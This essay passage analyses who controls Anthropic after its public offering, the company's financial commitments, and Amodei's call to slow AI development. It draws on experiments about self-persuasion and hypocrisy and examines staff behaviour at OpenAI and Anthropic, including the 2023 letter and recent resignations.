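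### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Shareholders had to approve the founders' special share before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

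| Holder | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect three of seven directors and decide most shareholder proposals | They cannot elect or remove the trust's directors this way |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T | It elects and removes the other four directors | It cannot run the company or set its strategy |
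| Employees other than the founders, through Class E | They vote on certain limited matters | The stock carries no share of the profits |
| Public investors, through Class A | They share 49.9% of the general vote | They lose whenever the founders vote together |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners, through Class N | They share in the profits | They have no vote unless the law requires one |

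Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' majority. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, they could win a board vote by four to three, provided all seven seats were filled. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had found no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a question. The directors might have to threaten to replace the chief executive. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's translation of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions,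 but in a case like this the trust would have to act through directors it had already chosen.

The trust loses its board majority if one of its seats is empty. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months the trust had the right to a majority and did not use it. One of its four appointments also needs another party's approval, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so the trust may not be able to secure a majority by itself.

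Permanently overruling the trust is harder than waiting for a vacancy. The founders cannot do it with their 50.1%, because it does not count in electing the trust's directors. Under the charter in force before the offering, turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The charter contained no way around this, so the writer loops inferred that any override must be in the agreement that set up the trust, which Anthropic had not published.

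Mowshowitz does not say how large a majority the founders and employees would need to overrule the trust together. If an override took two-thirds of the general vote, the founders would need a third of the Class A votes on top of their own. If it took 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. If the employees' stock also had to approve the override in a separate vote, the trust could not be overruled as long as either the founders or the staff supported it.

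On that reading, the founders would have to persuade the staff before they could remove the main formal check on themselves. Staff who joined for safety might well refuse, but they might agree if they believed the mission required it, and the founders could use the necessity argument to convince them. OpenAI's employees had no special stock in 2023, but their revolt helped bring Altman back.

The trust's independence is also uncertain. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees appoint their successors for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give notice of new appointments to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and the directors it has chosen give his view some support. They include a co-founder of Netflix, the head of the drug company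 Novartis and a former White House official. They may be good at challenging a chief executive, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

### The money raised and the money promised

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its public offering and another $26 billion privately to seven companies. The extra shares that its banks took up brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of this.

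Anthropic was not short of money before the offering. At the end of June it still held $131 billion, most of it in cash, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). But it also had very large bills ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that these included $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, a figure from the October filing. The final prospectus, in November, put commitments of all kinds at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September.

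The proceeds of the offering and the money Anthropic held in June add up to about $248 billion, ignoring what it earned and spent in between. That would cover the first year's commitments three and a half times over, but little more than a quarter of its total commitments. Anthropic can therefore easily afford a delay of six weeks, and could probably survive a year of slower growth. It might not survive a pause of several years unless it could cancel contracts or resell the computing power.

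Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is slightly less than the commitments due over the next twelve months. It also has to pay its staff, so it will eventually have to keep growing or draw on its savings. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a journalist's observation that much of the company's computing power comes from its competitors.

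Anthropic would receive some of its financing later if it installed chips more slowly. AMD, a chipmaker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD paid half at the offering, and the rest still depends on further deliveries. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

The commitments make slowing down harder. The pressure comes from contracts that Anthropic's leaders chose to sign, and from staff whose shares lose value if growth stops. Public investors cannot outvote the founders, so the leaders can't plausibly say that shareholders forced them to race. Slowing research would not leave all the chips idle, because Anthropic could use them to serve customers or study safety. But in late 2026 it was holding back new models from general release, which limited what it could sell.

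### A change of mind, or a rule that protects a lead

Amodei may have revised his argument even though doing so went against his commercial interest. He published his call to slow down weeks before asking investors for tens of billions of dollars, when a simpler story about growth would have been safer. He wants an agency that could stop his own company's training runs. In November he also accepted a delay without waiting for his rivals, which someone who only wanted to protect a lead would have avoided.

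Or he may have asked for a rule that suits a company in Anthropic's position. In September he promised that pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, and the only step he took alone was the one least likely to slow Anthropic down. He had considered two ways to pace development: limiting the computing power used for capabilities research, and blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. By November he preferred thresholds, which he says reward companies for making models safer. That is a good reason, and Gan's model somewhat supports the idea that safety effort and a limit on speed work best together. But thresholds are also much better than limits on computing power for a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

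Anthropic announced its costliest steps after it had sold its shares, so the steps could not reduce the amount it raised. It may have been waiting for the sale, or it may have needed those weeks to decide.

It is also unclear how much of a lead Anthropic had to protect. Karpf thought in September that it was winning, but Mowshowitz describes a rough third quarter in which its models did less well against OpenAI's and its revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months, which was slow only by Anthropic's own standards. A company that is losing ground also has a reason to want everyone to slow down, so self-interest could explain Amodei's call whether Anthropic was ahead or behind.

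The September essay is therefore poor evidence of motive. On balance, the November actions suggest a real change of mind, because they required some sacrifice and did not depend on others. They are only modest evidence, since Anthropic can absorb a six-week delay and end the experiments whenever it likes.

January will be informative if a rival has released a stronger model by then and the safety work is unfinished. A leader who believes his September argument should extend the delay, or at least explain what has changed to make proceeding safe enough, while one who wanted to preserve a lead would probably start training and cite the rival. It would also be telling if Anthropic lengthened its 14-day wait towards the 60 days it wants in law while its competitors had no wait.

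Legislation in Congress may provide a harder test of Anthropic's motives. Any workable threshold will sometimes stop one company's model and let a competitor's through. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if Anthropic supported a bill that would probably stop its own next model first, or kept supporting pacing after it had clearly fallen behind. Self-interest would become much more likely if the company backed the principle in public while lobbying for exemptions that cover its own models. The embedded evaluators could help outsiders judge, provided Anthropic lets them publish findings it dislikes.

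## Experiments on self-persuasion and on leaders who change their reasons

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all defend their companies' strategies with apparent conviction. Economists and psychologists have tested how easily people come to believe what they benefit from arguing, and how audiences react when a leader abandons a position. They did not study AI companies, and most participants were students or people recruited online, who had far less at stake than a chief executive. But the experiments can show that a psychological process exists and roughly how strong it is.

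### Arguing for a randomly assigned side

People usually argue for what they already believe, which makes it hard to tell whether the arguing has changed their minds. Debating competitions avoid this because the organisers assign the sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports experiments at four international tournaments, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered one survey just before they spoke and another after an hour of debate.

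In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability that certain statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. When the motion was to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was about how many British people thought open borders did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would come first in at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Accurate estimates won prizes of up to €50, so debaters who merely repeated their side's line could expect to win less money.

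The two sides had the same beliefs before they knew the topic. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated the facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win the debates in the other rooms. Debaters' own political leanings shifted their factual beliefs by only 4.6 points, though most were fairly liberal, which left less room for political disagreement. The amount they gave to a charity connected with the topic barely changed before the debate.

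The gap between the two sides' factual beliefs was still 5.1 points after the debate, and the change from before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters had listened to each other, though, since they could now think of 25% more arguments for the opposing side. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap remained.

Three further results bear on whether experts would do better:

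- Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as much bias about facts (4.1 points against 10.0), but just as much about the strength of their side.
- Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference.
- The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias well. They expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where it was 7.8.

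The last result suggests that people can know about this bias and still be affected by it. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its work on AI may have biased its expectations, but the admission therefore offers little protection against the bias.

Ordinary preparation seems to be part of the cause. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they did not fully correct for having searched harder for those arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this lopsided search explains 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. A chief executive who spends months assembling reasons for a funding round does the same kind of search for much longer.

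Believing one's own case may also make a person more persuasive. Debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence is borderline. In an earlier laboratory experiment, described by two of the same researchers on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), people became more confident that they had done well on an intelligence test when they learned they could earn money by persuading others of it. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence directly and found that this made them more persuasive. If the same is true at work, conviction helps a leader win over investors and staff, whatever its source.

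### Learning about the money first

Other experiments vary when people find out what they stand to gain. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client and offered a commission on one of them. Some advisers learned which investment paid the commission before they reviewed the two, and others learned afterwards. In a version with 900 online participants, summarised by Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of advisers who said that the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. The researchers did not pay for accuracy on that question, so some advisers may have claimed a belief they didn't hold.

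In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (2023), two of the same economists, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, repeated the test in a simpler form. Product A pays the client $2 with a probability of 60%. Product B pays $2 with a probability of either 80% or 40%, and the adviser does not know which. The adviser sees one random draw from B as a clue and earns a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular one of the two products. A conflict arises when the clue favours one product and the commission the other.

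When the commission conflicted with the clue, 79% of advisers recommended the product that earned them a commission if they learned about the commission before seeing the clue, compared with 62% if they saw the clue first. When there was no conflict, the order made almost no difference.

Every adviser knew about the commission before making a recommendation, so the order should not have mattered if they were simply weighing 15 cents against the client's interest. It did matter, which suggests that people read the evidence differently once they know which answer pays. But 62% is already high, so most of the self-serving advice did not depend on the order, and much of it may have been plain self-interest. The direct evidence that advisers distorted their beliefs was also weaker than the evidence about what they recommended.

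Advisers who saw the clue and the commission together behaved much like those who saw the commission first. This is discouraging for AI companies, where leaders and staff usually know about their shares before they judge whether the next model is safe to release.

The economists then let people choose the order. The participants included 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, and who took the commission about as often as everyone else. In the online sample, 41% would give up a third of their commission to learn about it first, which makes it easier to be selfish, while 30% would give up as much to see the evidence first. So some people try to protect their judgement, and they partly succeed. People who wanted to see the evidence first and got to do so were 9 percentage points less likely to give self-serving advice than people who wanted to but did not.

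Writing down a standard in advance seems to be less effective. In the experiments in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, participants said what they thought a fair wage would be before they had a chance to overpay themselves. This did not stop them from overpaying themselves, although earlier research and ordinary people's intuitions suggested it would. A company's founding charter also sets a standard before the temptation arrives, but it is public and other people can hold the company to it.

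### How large the effects are

Schwardmann and colleagues put the results of many experiments on a common scale, the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers normally vary.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mock lawsuit, learning one's side before or after reading the case | 94 | 1.09 and 0.93 on two measures |
| The same lawsuit, repeated by other researchers in 2019 | Not given | 0.65 and 0.39 |
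| *Bribing the Self* | 900 | 1.52 |
| Persuading others aloud of one's test score | 688 | 0.31 |
| Persuading others in writing of one's test score | 600 | 0.11 |
| Debating tournaments | 473 | 0.26 for facts, 0.23 for confidence, 0.05 for donations |

The replication of the lawsuit experiment found an effect about half the original size. The effects in the debating tournaments average about a fifth the size of those in the earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because journals prefer to publish large effects and experimenters choose topics likely to produce them. The tournaments are probably the better guide, since the debaters were skilled, motivated and paid to be accurate. Their results suggest that arguing for something shifts beliefs moderately. It could easily settle a question for someone who was undecided, but it does not usually turn a firm opponent into a believer.

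There are some signs of the same process in working life. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who put their own money into the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Other research found that people who worked in mortgage sales before the 2008 crisis did worse with their own property than colleagues in other jobs. A seller who only wanted to fool customers would have kept their own money elsewhere. But neither group's beliefs were randomly assigned, so optimists may have chosen those careers.

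### The price of abandoning a moral position

A leader who changes course, for good reasons or bad, has to explain the change. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) ran 15 studies, with 5,552 participants in total, on how audiences react to leaders who do this, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*.

*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes an experiment with nearly 800 people recruited online. They read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician gave either a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") or a pragmatic one, such as the cost of changing government systems, and later switched sides. Participants rated the politician before and after the switch.

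Participants considered politicians who had started with a moral reason more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started with a pragmatic one, and the perceived hypocrisy accounted for the other two judgements. Even people who agreed with the new position saw some hypocrisy. The pattern also appeared in business settings, for example when a manager was deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. The effect was modest and did not appear in some of the studies, but it remained when the researchers combined them all.

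Kreps told the University of Utah, where she worked, that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first". An AI company founded on a mission gains this advantage when recruiting, but risks the penalty if it later appears to abandon the mission.

Kreps and colleagues tested several ways for leaders to limit the damage to their image when they change their view, and only two showed promise. Leaders looked braver if they said that a personal experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, had transformed their view. It also helped to blame outside circumstances rather than admit to a change of opinion. Neither approach made leaders look less hypocritical.

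A leader therefore has good reason to deny that any moral position has changed. If the mission is the same and only the means are different, the change is pragmatic, and audiences forgive pragmatic changes more easily. OpenAI said that its restructuring would advance its mission, and Hassabis presented DeepMind's merger into Google as the next step towards AGI. But a leader whose purpose had not changed would say the same thing, so we cannot tell from such statements whether a leader's purpose has changed.

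Later research suggests that these effects may not be specific to moral views. *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2023) found many of the same effects when a person was very committed to a view, or when the view was closely tied to their other beliefs. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, reports that the more certain people sound, the more surprising it is when they contradict themselves, and the more hypocritical they seem. If surprise matters that much, many small changes should make a company seem less hypocritical than one large change. That could apply to the six changes OpenAI made to its mission statement in its tax filings, though it does not show that anyone planned them that way.

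Leaders could avoid the problem by being less absolute at the start, but audiences may punish that too. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023), Huppert, Herzog and colleagues report six studies of attitudes to honesty, with 3,545 participants. They found that admitting to a flexible standard can hurt a speaker more than taking an absolute position and failing to live up to it. If a founder had announced in 2015 that the lab would stay a nonprofit only until it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, the statement might have been more accurate, but the lab might have recruited fewer people.

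SPSP, a society of social psychologists, advises speakers to appeal to rights and duties if they want to convey moral conviction, and to talk about harms and benefits if they want to play it down. The necessity argument is mostly about harms and benefits. A leader who moves from "we owe this to the public" to "this will produce the best outcome" therefore gains some freedom to change course again.

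In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, Fritz points out a serious weakness in these studies. Participants read a few sentences about a stranger, without the details that people normally use to tell a real change of mind from a convenient one. Employees of an AI company have watched their leaders for years and can ask them questions, so they may be either more forgiving than the participants or less. Fritz also warns that leaders who fear being called hypocrites may keep defending their old position in public after privately abandoning it. He is writing about elected politicians, but a founder whose staff joined because of the old position probably faces a similar temptation.

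### What people will ask of a passionate worker

Employees' commitment to a mission can also change what other people think it is fair to ask of them. In one experiment in *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation* (Kim et al., 2020), participants read about an artist whose boss asked him to do unreasonable things, such as leave a family outing to work or clean the office toilet. Those who read that the artist was passionate about his job thought the demands were more legitimate than those who read that he was less passionate. Across the experiments, participants tended to assume that passionate workers would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward.

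Onlookers made these judgements, and nobody asked the artist for a view. AI researchers are also among the best-paid employees in the world, so unpaid work is not their main problem. But a manager who assumes that staff would do anything for the mission may not notice when they disagree with the strategy, and may interpret their long hours as support for it.

### From debaters to executives

Several differences suggest that self-persuasion would be stronger among the people who run AI companies than among these participants. Debaters argued for an hour, while founders have made the same case for years, often to people who already agreed with them. The commission in the standard advice game was 15 cents, whereas Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. But a bigger stake does not necessarily mean a proportionally bigger bias. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the commission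 tenfold and a hundredfold without clearly changing the effect of information order, although even the largest commission was only $15.

Expertise has the opposite effect, at least on beliefs about facts. An AI researcher is probably harder to mislead about whether a model passed a test than about whether the company's overall strategy is wise. The judgement about strategy is more like the debaters' confidence in their side, which did not improve with experience. Mistakes in it are also slow to correct, because nobody will know for years whether having a careful company at the frontier made AI safer.

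Ordinary employees fall in between. Many own valuable shares, but researchers who never have to defend the company to investors or recruits have fewer occasions than managers and recruiters to persuade themselves that its strategy is right.

The most important difference from the founders is that the debaters were assigned their sides at random. Many people started or joined these companies because they already thought that careful developers should build AI, and no experiment can show how much of their present confidence comes from that earlier belief and how much from years of defending it.

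How convinced a leader sounds is therefore weak evidence of how they reached a conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of leaders who reached the necessity argument through independent reasoning would sound convinced, as would 80% of those who had talked themselves into it. If the two kinds of leader were equally common, hearing one sound convinced would raise the probability of independent reasoning only from 50% to 53%.

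Conviction is somewhat better evidence against outright lying, since the debaters backed their new beliefs with money. A judgement made before the speaker had much to gain from it, such as Ilya Sutskever's 2017 estimate of the computing power OpenAI would need, deserves more weight than conviction.

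## What staff did: letters, retention and resignations

A chief executive who is convinced of a strategy still needs hundreds of researchers to carry it out, so their letters and resignations are further evidence about the necessity argument and how leaders win support for it.

### How loyalty to a mission can become support for a strategy

A researcher might join a lab because she wants AI to be safe. Her managers tell her, perhaps rightly, that the lab can make AI safer only if it stays at the frontier. When a colleague suggests delaying the next model, she thinks this would weaken the lab and so make AI more dangerous. If she comes to doubt the strategy, resigning feels like giving her job to someone who cares less about safety. Her shares are also worth several million dollars, provided the lab keeps growing. Without being asked to give up her values, she now supports almost everything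 that a colleague who came for the money would support.

Each step is reasonable by itself, and none requires her managers to be cynical. Leaders who believed every word would win the same support as leaders who believed none of it, so staff support is poor evidence of a leader's sincerity. But if people do reason this way, we should expect some kinds of behaviour and be surprised by others. (Shares "vest" when an employee has worked long enough to keep them.)

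| Step | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| People join for the mission | They turn down better-paid offers | They leave for money as readily as people at companies without such a mission |
| Leaders tie the mission to the company's position | Staff treat damage to the company as damage to the mission | Staff accept that the mission might require the company to shrink or close |
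| A slower choice looks like harm to the mission | Staff support slowing down only if rivals do too | Staff press their own company to slow down alone |
| Leaving looks like abandoning the mission | Worried people stay, and say that someone worse would replace them | Worried people resign, especially if they leave the industry |
| Equity points the same way | Staff back whatever protects the share price | Staff leave before their shares vest, or support decisions that would lower the price |

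The right-hand column is the more useful one, because someone who worked only for money would also protect the share price.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to choose publicly between their chief executive and the nonprofit board that controlled the company. The main accounts from the time are a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023).

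| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications", and removed Greg Brockman as a director. Brockman then quit. |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman went to OpenAI's offices, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. |
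| Monday 20 November | Staff circulated a letter threatening to leave. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed it. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late that night, Altman got his job back. |

The signatories, about 97% of the company, appealed to the mission. They told the directors that the way the board had fired Altman had "undermined our mission and company". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints part of the letter, in which they said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that every director resign and suggested Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, as a replacement.

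They also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They evidently thought this proved the directors unfit, but it is close to what OpenAI had promised in its Charter. By committing to stop competing with a more advanced rival and help it, OpenAI had already accepted that its mission could survive without the company. A nonprofit board that could never let its company fail would also have little power over it.

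The directors may still have been wrong about November 2023. Most of the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, which had no such Charter. Ilya Sutskever, the director and chief scientist who had helped to remove Altman, has since said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that November 2023 was not one of them. The signatories went further and treated the idea itself as absurd, as the second step predicts.

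The crisis is a much poorer test of the third step, because nobody had offered the staff a slower strategy to accept or reject. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety" and that it did not oppose selling AI products. The board had fired a popular chief executive and would not explain why, and employees of an ordinary company might have rebelled at that too.

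### Loyalty, money and fear of collapse

Many employees were about to become rich from a share sale. Investors led by Thrive Capital had agreed to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. If the 770 employees had sold all $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each, though other shareholders could sell too. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) reported that the sale had been in its final stages. Fortune (2023) described it as "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. The sale was on track again as soon as he returned, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, and Gulf News reported its completion the following year.

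The jobs at Microsoft made the threat to leave more believable, because nobody who signed risked unemployment. Other companies were recruiting too, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. But few signatories seem to have wanted to leave. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that staff saw Microsoft as bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. Wccftech, covering the same report, adds that the threat was a bluff and that some felt pressure to sign.

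Altman's return to OpenAI was the best outcome for employees who thought he was good for the mission, for those who wanted to sell shares and for those who feared that the company would fall apart. Signing the letter was the obvious way for each of them to get it. Many people probably had all three motives at once and never had to find out which was strongest.

Fear of collapse also reinforced itself, because each new signature made collapse more likely and gave the next person a better reason to sign. The research scientist Noam Brown warned that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". His warning was true mainly because employees like him were threatening to leave. By Monday night, someone who agreed with the board would have had to join 23 holdouts at a company Altman would probably soon lead again.

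Sutskever's signature is the best reason not to read the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman. He had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but then signed the letter demanding his return. He testified in 2026 that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatures of people who had much less information are hardly better evidence of what they thought of Altman.

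The letter also complicates the fourth step. Leaving did not look like abandoning the mission when everyone planned to leave together, which suggests that staff were more loyal to their colleagues and leaders than to the organisation that legally held the mission. Signing also did not predict who would stay. Sutskever, a signatory, had co-founded a rival lab by the following June. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who also signed, resigned that September, as Fortune (2024) reported.

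If the board had held out, staff would have had to decide whether to give up the share sale and follow Altman to Microsoft, and their choices might have made their motives easier to distinguish. According to the Irish Times report, the directors were prepared to find out whether staff would carry out their threat to leave. But they gave way first, under pressure from investors as well as staff. A secret ballot a month after the share sale closed would also have helped, but nobody held one.

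### "Missionaries will beat mercenaries"

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers. EMARKETER, citing Wired, reported that Meta's best offers were worth up to $300 million over four years. Altman responded in a memo to staff that he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was and that, although there would always be some mercenaries, "missionaries will beat mercenaries". According to Fortune (2025), he also told them that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and "had to go quite far down their list".

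Altman's language made a job offer a test of character. It implied that anyone who accepted was a mercenary, and probably a second-rate one, while anyone who stayed at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars was a missionary. The fourth step works in much the same way. Altman did not argue in the memo that researchers could do more good at OpenAI than at Meta, though he may have thought this too obvious to need an argument.

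In the same memo, he said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers, and the company was "recalibrating comp", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* mocked the double standard of treating Meta's money as mercenary and OpenAI's as part of the mission.

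The mockery is a little unfair, because a lab's leaders can sincerely believe in its mission and still have to pay staff what they could earn elsewhere. But the pay review suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not expect the mission alone to keep their researchers.

Meta hired at least eight OpenAI researchers by Futurism's count, and at least nine staff by TechRepublic's. These are small numbers given the sums on offer, but nobody outside the companies knows how many offers Meta made. The low numbers would be good evidence of commitment to the mission if hundreds of people had refused $100 million, but almost no evidence if Meta had made only a dozen such offers.

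SignalFire, a venture capital firm, has broader figures, which Fortune (2025) published a month before Altman's memo:

| Company | Staff hired in the previous two years who had stayed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

OpenAI kept its recent recruits only slightly better than Meta, which does not claim a comparable mission. This is some evidence against the first step, at least for OpenAI in those years. Anthropic kept its recruits much better. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. This fits Amodei's belief that responsible practices attract recruits, but it would fit equally well if people preferred a younger company whose shares had more room to rise. SignalFire recorded where engineers went but could not record why.

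### What Anthropic asks its recruits

Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about the fifth step too. Fore (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, that Amodei was concerned about whether the company could retain staff who were committed to its mission when the rewards were so large. Interviewers had begun asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

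The question describes a choice that would separate people motivated by the mission from those motivated by money, but it is easy to pass because any candidate can guess the answer the company wants. Some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for coaching before their interviews. One candidate who admitted that a worthless stock would make them unhappy later wrote about it on an anonymous forum. A company that relied heavily on the question might reject its more honest applicants.

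Anthropic could learn more from what people do with their pay, for instance by letting recruits choose between salary and stock, or by tracking who leaves after selling their stock. This information will matter more as the company grows. In August it was advertising about 90 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. New salespeople may care about safety too, but they have less reason than the founders' first recruits to join because of it. Employees also now hold stock that lets them vote on certain matters.

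Anthropic's statement of values also contains a small version of the second step. According to the statement, the mission "gives us a shared purpose" and lets staff "act swiftly together" rather than pull in different directions. Shared purpose does have that effect, but an employee who thinks the company should act less swiftly then seems to be pulling in a different direction.

### People who left

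Anthropic exists because the fourth step failed at OpenAI. Its founders left a leading lab that claimed to serve humanity, and evidently did not feel they were deserting the cause. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. Both cases show that staff can separate a mission from the company that claims it.

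The departures of the Amodeis and Leike from OpenAI are weaker evidence against the necessity argument, because all three still believed that a careful company should be at the frontier. They had concluded only that OpenAI was not that company. The Amodeis founded another frontier lab, which added a competitor to the race, and Leike strengthened that lab by joining it within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

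Resignations from Anthropic have been rarer, or at least less public. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left in 2026. In a letter quoted by The American Bazaar, he wrote that while at Anthropic he had often found it hard to "truly let our values govern our actions". He did not name a decision in that passage, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant the company's strategy or an ordinary human weakness.

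Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. In a series of posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that Anthropic's staff believed no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

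This former insider's account of the second and third steps matches what Anthropic's leaders say in public. Coxon also asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", reasoning that also appears in OpenAI's founding emails.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, while the company was preparing to go public. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so unlike the Amodeis and Leike, he did not take the argument to another lab. His departure is a clear exception to the last two steps and makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

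It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic behaves, because Coxon had worked there for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is more informative than his general warning, because if staff overestimate how close or how reckless their rivals are, they will sincerely believe the necessity argument when it is wrong.

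### People who agreed and stayed

Two senior colleagues supported Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but wrote that it still lacked "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he considered the risk from current models low but worried about systems that AI itself would help to build.

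Hubinger's reply contradicts a crude version of the loyalty account, in which committed employees stop noticing the danger or keep quiet about it. But it fits the fourth step well, because a high risk is a reason to stay for someone who thinks a rival would be more reckless. *The Next Web* saw this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of AI, also compares Hubinger, who stayed, with Coxon, who left. They hardly disagree about the risk, so their views of it can't explain why they chose differently.

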